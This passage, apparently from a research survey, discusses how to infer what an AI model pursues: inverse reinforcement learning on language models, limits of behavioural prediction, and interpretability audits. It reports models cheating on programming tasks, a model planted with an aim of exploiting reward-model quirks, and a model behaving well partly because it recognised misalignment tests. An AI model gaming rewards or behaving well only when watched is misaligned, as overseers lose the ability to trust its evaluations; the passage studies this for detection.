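These results suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of correct actions, but they do not show what it learned. A model that cares about the principles and one that has learned to imitate a principled character would both do better on new dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training tasks reward it.

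Other evidence on how well such training generalises is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true because a fix for a well-defined failure can transfer to new tests of that failure without changing the model's character as a whole.

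### Whether there is a stable objective to find

Narrow effects of this kind raise the possibility that a model has no single objective. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then treats the scenario as a story and continues it like science fiction. Models trained on Anthropic's principles also described their own beliefs differently from Claude's. In another experiment at Anthropic, a model cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation.

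An observer can always attribute an objective to such a model by giving it a separate motive for each situation. In the extreme case this only restates the behaviour, like the reward for playing exactly the moves that Clara plays. The attribution is useful only if a short description of the objective predicts the model's behaviour in situations that the observer did not use to write the description. By that standard, a model can have a stable objective in programming but none that covers both programming and conversation.

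### Inferring a reward from a language model's answers

Some researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models to find out what the models learned from training. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the original model with one from the trained model, and treated the trained model's continuation as the preferred one.

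They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features computed by a language model. They estimated a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set, starting with a broad distribution and updating it with the Bradley-Terry formula in five rounds. Each round started from the distribution that the previous round produced.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the final reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75% of pairs. Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model using inferred rewards from different rounds. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier itself did, and the text stayed readable.

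The researchers could also use the spread of the distribution to recognise outputs affected by irrelevant keywords they had inserted into prompts. The rewards for these outputs were unusually uncertain. In a random pair of one affected and one normal output, the affected one had the more uncertain reward about 87% of the time, while a toxicity score alone did little better than chance. This is partly because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows mathematically as its features move away from their average. An auditor can still treat high uncertainty as a sign not to rely on the inferred reward for an unusual text.

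Bou and colleagues also take the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that ambiguity about the reward has shrunk. They measure the distribution's volume by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the sequential procedure. Accuracy barely changed, at 76% and 75%. The difference in volume looks large because it adds up over all the weights. If there are 2,048 weights, one for each dimension of Llama-3.2-1B's internal states, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%.

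Even that decrease need not reflect new information, because the method treats the uncertainties of the weights as independent. In the earlier example, the two answers in each pair always differ equally in accuracy and length, so the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. Each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1. After about 940 comparisons in which the same kind of answer wins 88% of the time, the uncertainties are roughly as follows.

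| Quantity | Exact standard deviation | With independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two weights | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the two weights | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The exact uncertainty about the difference is as large as it was at the start, but the approximation makes it look ten times smaller. Exact updating would give the same distribution whether the data arrived all at once or in five rounds, so splitting the same data into rounds cannot by itself make a reward more identifiable.

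Even with exact calculations, a narrow distribution would show only which weights fit best among the features considered. Suppose an observer of the original CoinRun levels considers a single feature, whether the agent touches the coin. The agent touches it in every level, so the distribution narrows around a large positive weight. The agent may actually be heading for the end of the level, but the calculation cannot reveal this because "reaches the end" is not among the features. If the observer adds that feature, the calculation cannot separate the two weights.

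A further weakness is the assumption that the trained model chose its own continuations over the original model's. It was never given the original model's continuations, so it made no such choice. One could also compute a reward directly from the two models' probabilities, as in direct preference optimisation, but such a reward exists for any trained model, whatever its motives. If training on an inferred reward reproduces the original training result, the reward is useful for training, but the new model could still come to pursue yet another objective.

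Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs of texts that the inferred reward misranks or scores almost equally. One version of their method requires a larger gap between the scores in these pairs. They prove that this shrinks the set of acceptable weights, but it excludes only small scales and doesn't rule out any ranking of texts. Any weights that met the old requirement also meet the new one once they are multiplied by a large enough number, which doesn't change how they rank texts.

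Patel and colleagues compared rewards inferred from 20,000 pairs with the toxicity classifier's reward. The table shows the maximum-entropy versions. F1 measures how well the inferred reward classifies texts, and the distance ignores differences in scale and zero point.

| How the method identifies difficult pairs | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from the training reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
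| It treats all pairs alike | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| By labels from the classifier | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| By small gaps in the inferred reward | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier was thus the farthest from the reward that the researchers had used. Focusing on difficult pairs did improve retraining. About 6% of outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the classifier's own reward. Both groups of researchers measure success against the training reward, which they already knew, and neither tests whether the trained network pursues it.

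### Predicting decisions in a new environment

An observer may be able to predict what a model will do without recovering its objective, as one can for a linear controller. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this is possible. They assume that an AI chooses the action with the best expected result according to its model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts what each action does in the training environment. They also assume that the observer knows the goal and has unlimited data from that environment.

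In one example, a medical AI chooses between a new treatment and an old one. Good blood pressure is present in 40% of patients. The new treatment cures all of these patients, and the old one cures half. Each treatment cures a third of the remaining patients. The AI therefore prefers the new treatment, because it cures 60% of patients overall and the old one cures 40%.

Suppose every patient now also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure was already good. For the other 60%, the data don't show what either treatment would do after the drug, because these patients may differ in other ways that affect recovery. The AI may believe a treatment would cure all of them or none.

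| Treatment | Cures among the original 40% | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40% of all patients | 40% | 100% |
| Old | 20% of all patients | 20% | 80% |

The AI could therefore expect the new treatment to do anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than the old one to 80 points better, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. If 80% of patients had started with good blood pressure, with the same cure rates, the new treatment would cure at least 80% and the old one at most 60%, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose the new one. Prediction is easier in familiar situations, and Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from several environments can narrow the range further.

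The range widens if the AI has learned a goal of its own. Suppose that when doctors measure a recovery, the AI's internal standard agrees at least 90% of the time. The new treatment could then be up to 64 points worse by that standard, instead of 40. With no assumption about how the AI's standard relates to the doctors' measure, the observer learns nothing about the AI's choice. Training data also can't rule out any decision if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

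These are worst cases over every causal model that fits the data. Someone who knows more about how the treatments work, or about what the AI believes, can make narrower predictions. The results still show that knowing an AI's goal is not enough to predict its behaviour in new circumstances, because its beliefs about those circumstances can be just as ambiguous.

### Evidence from inside the network

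Two models that behave identically can differ in their internal calculations, so examining those calculations could distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour. But the observer has to know what each internal quantity represents, as with the poker player who called either to win or to lose.

Researchers can test methods for finding a model's objective on a model whose objective they have planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents describing about fifty supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks. The model also exploited quirks they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests a general aim of getting high scores from reward models instead of a set of separate habits. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated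 the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The experiment shows that wider access can help, but it does not show how much of the success came from looking inside the network, because the training data also contained clues. An objective that researchers plant through documents may also be easier to find than one that develops unintentionally over millions of rewards.

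Internal evidence can be especially useful when a model might recognise that it is being tested. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly well behaved in Anthropic's misalignment tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. A well-meaning model would behave well in such tests, but so would a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers therefore suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent this recognition, and the model misbehaved more often. This was evidence that recognising the tests had contributed to its good scores.

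Lindsey expects such methods to become more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than its predecessors without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Methods that translate a model's internal states into text can suggest what it is pursuing, but the translation may be wrong. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a review of recent research, recommends using one such method in audits before release to generate hypotheses, which auditors then check independently. For example, if a translation suggests that a programming model is tracking its test score, auditors can give the model a task where the tests conflict with the user's request, then suppress the internal pattern that was translated and see whether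 the model's choice changes.
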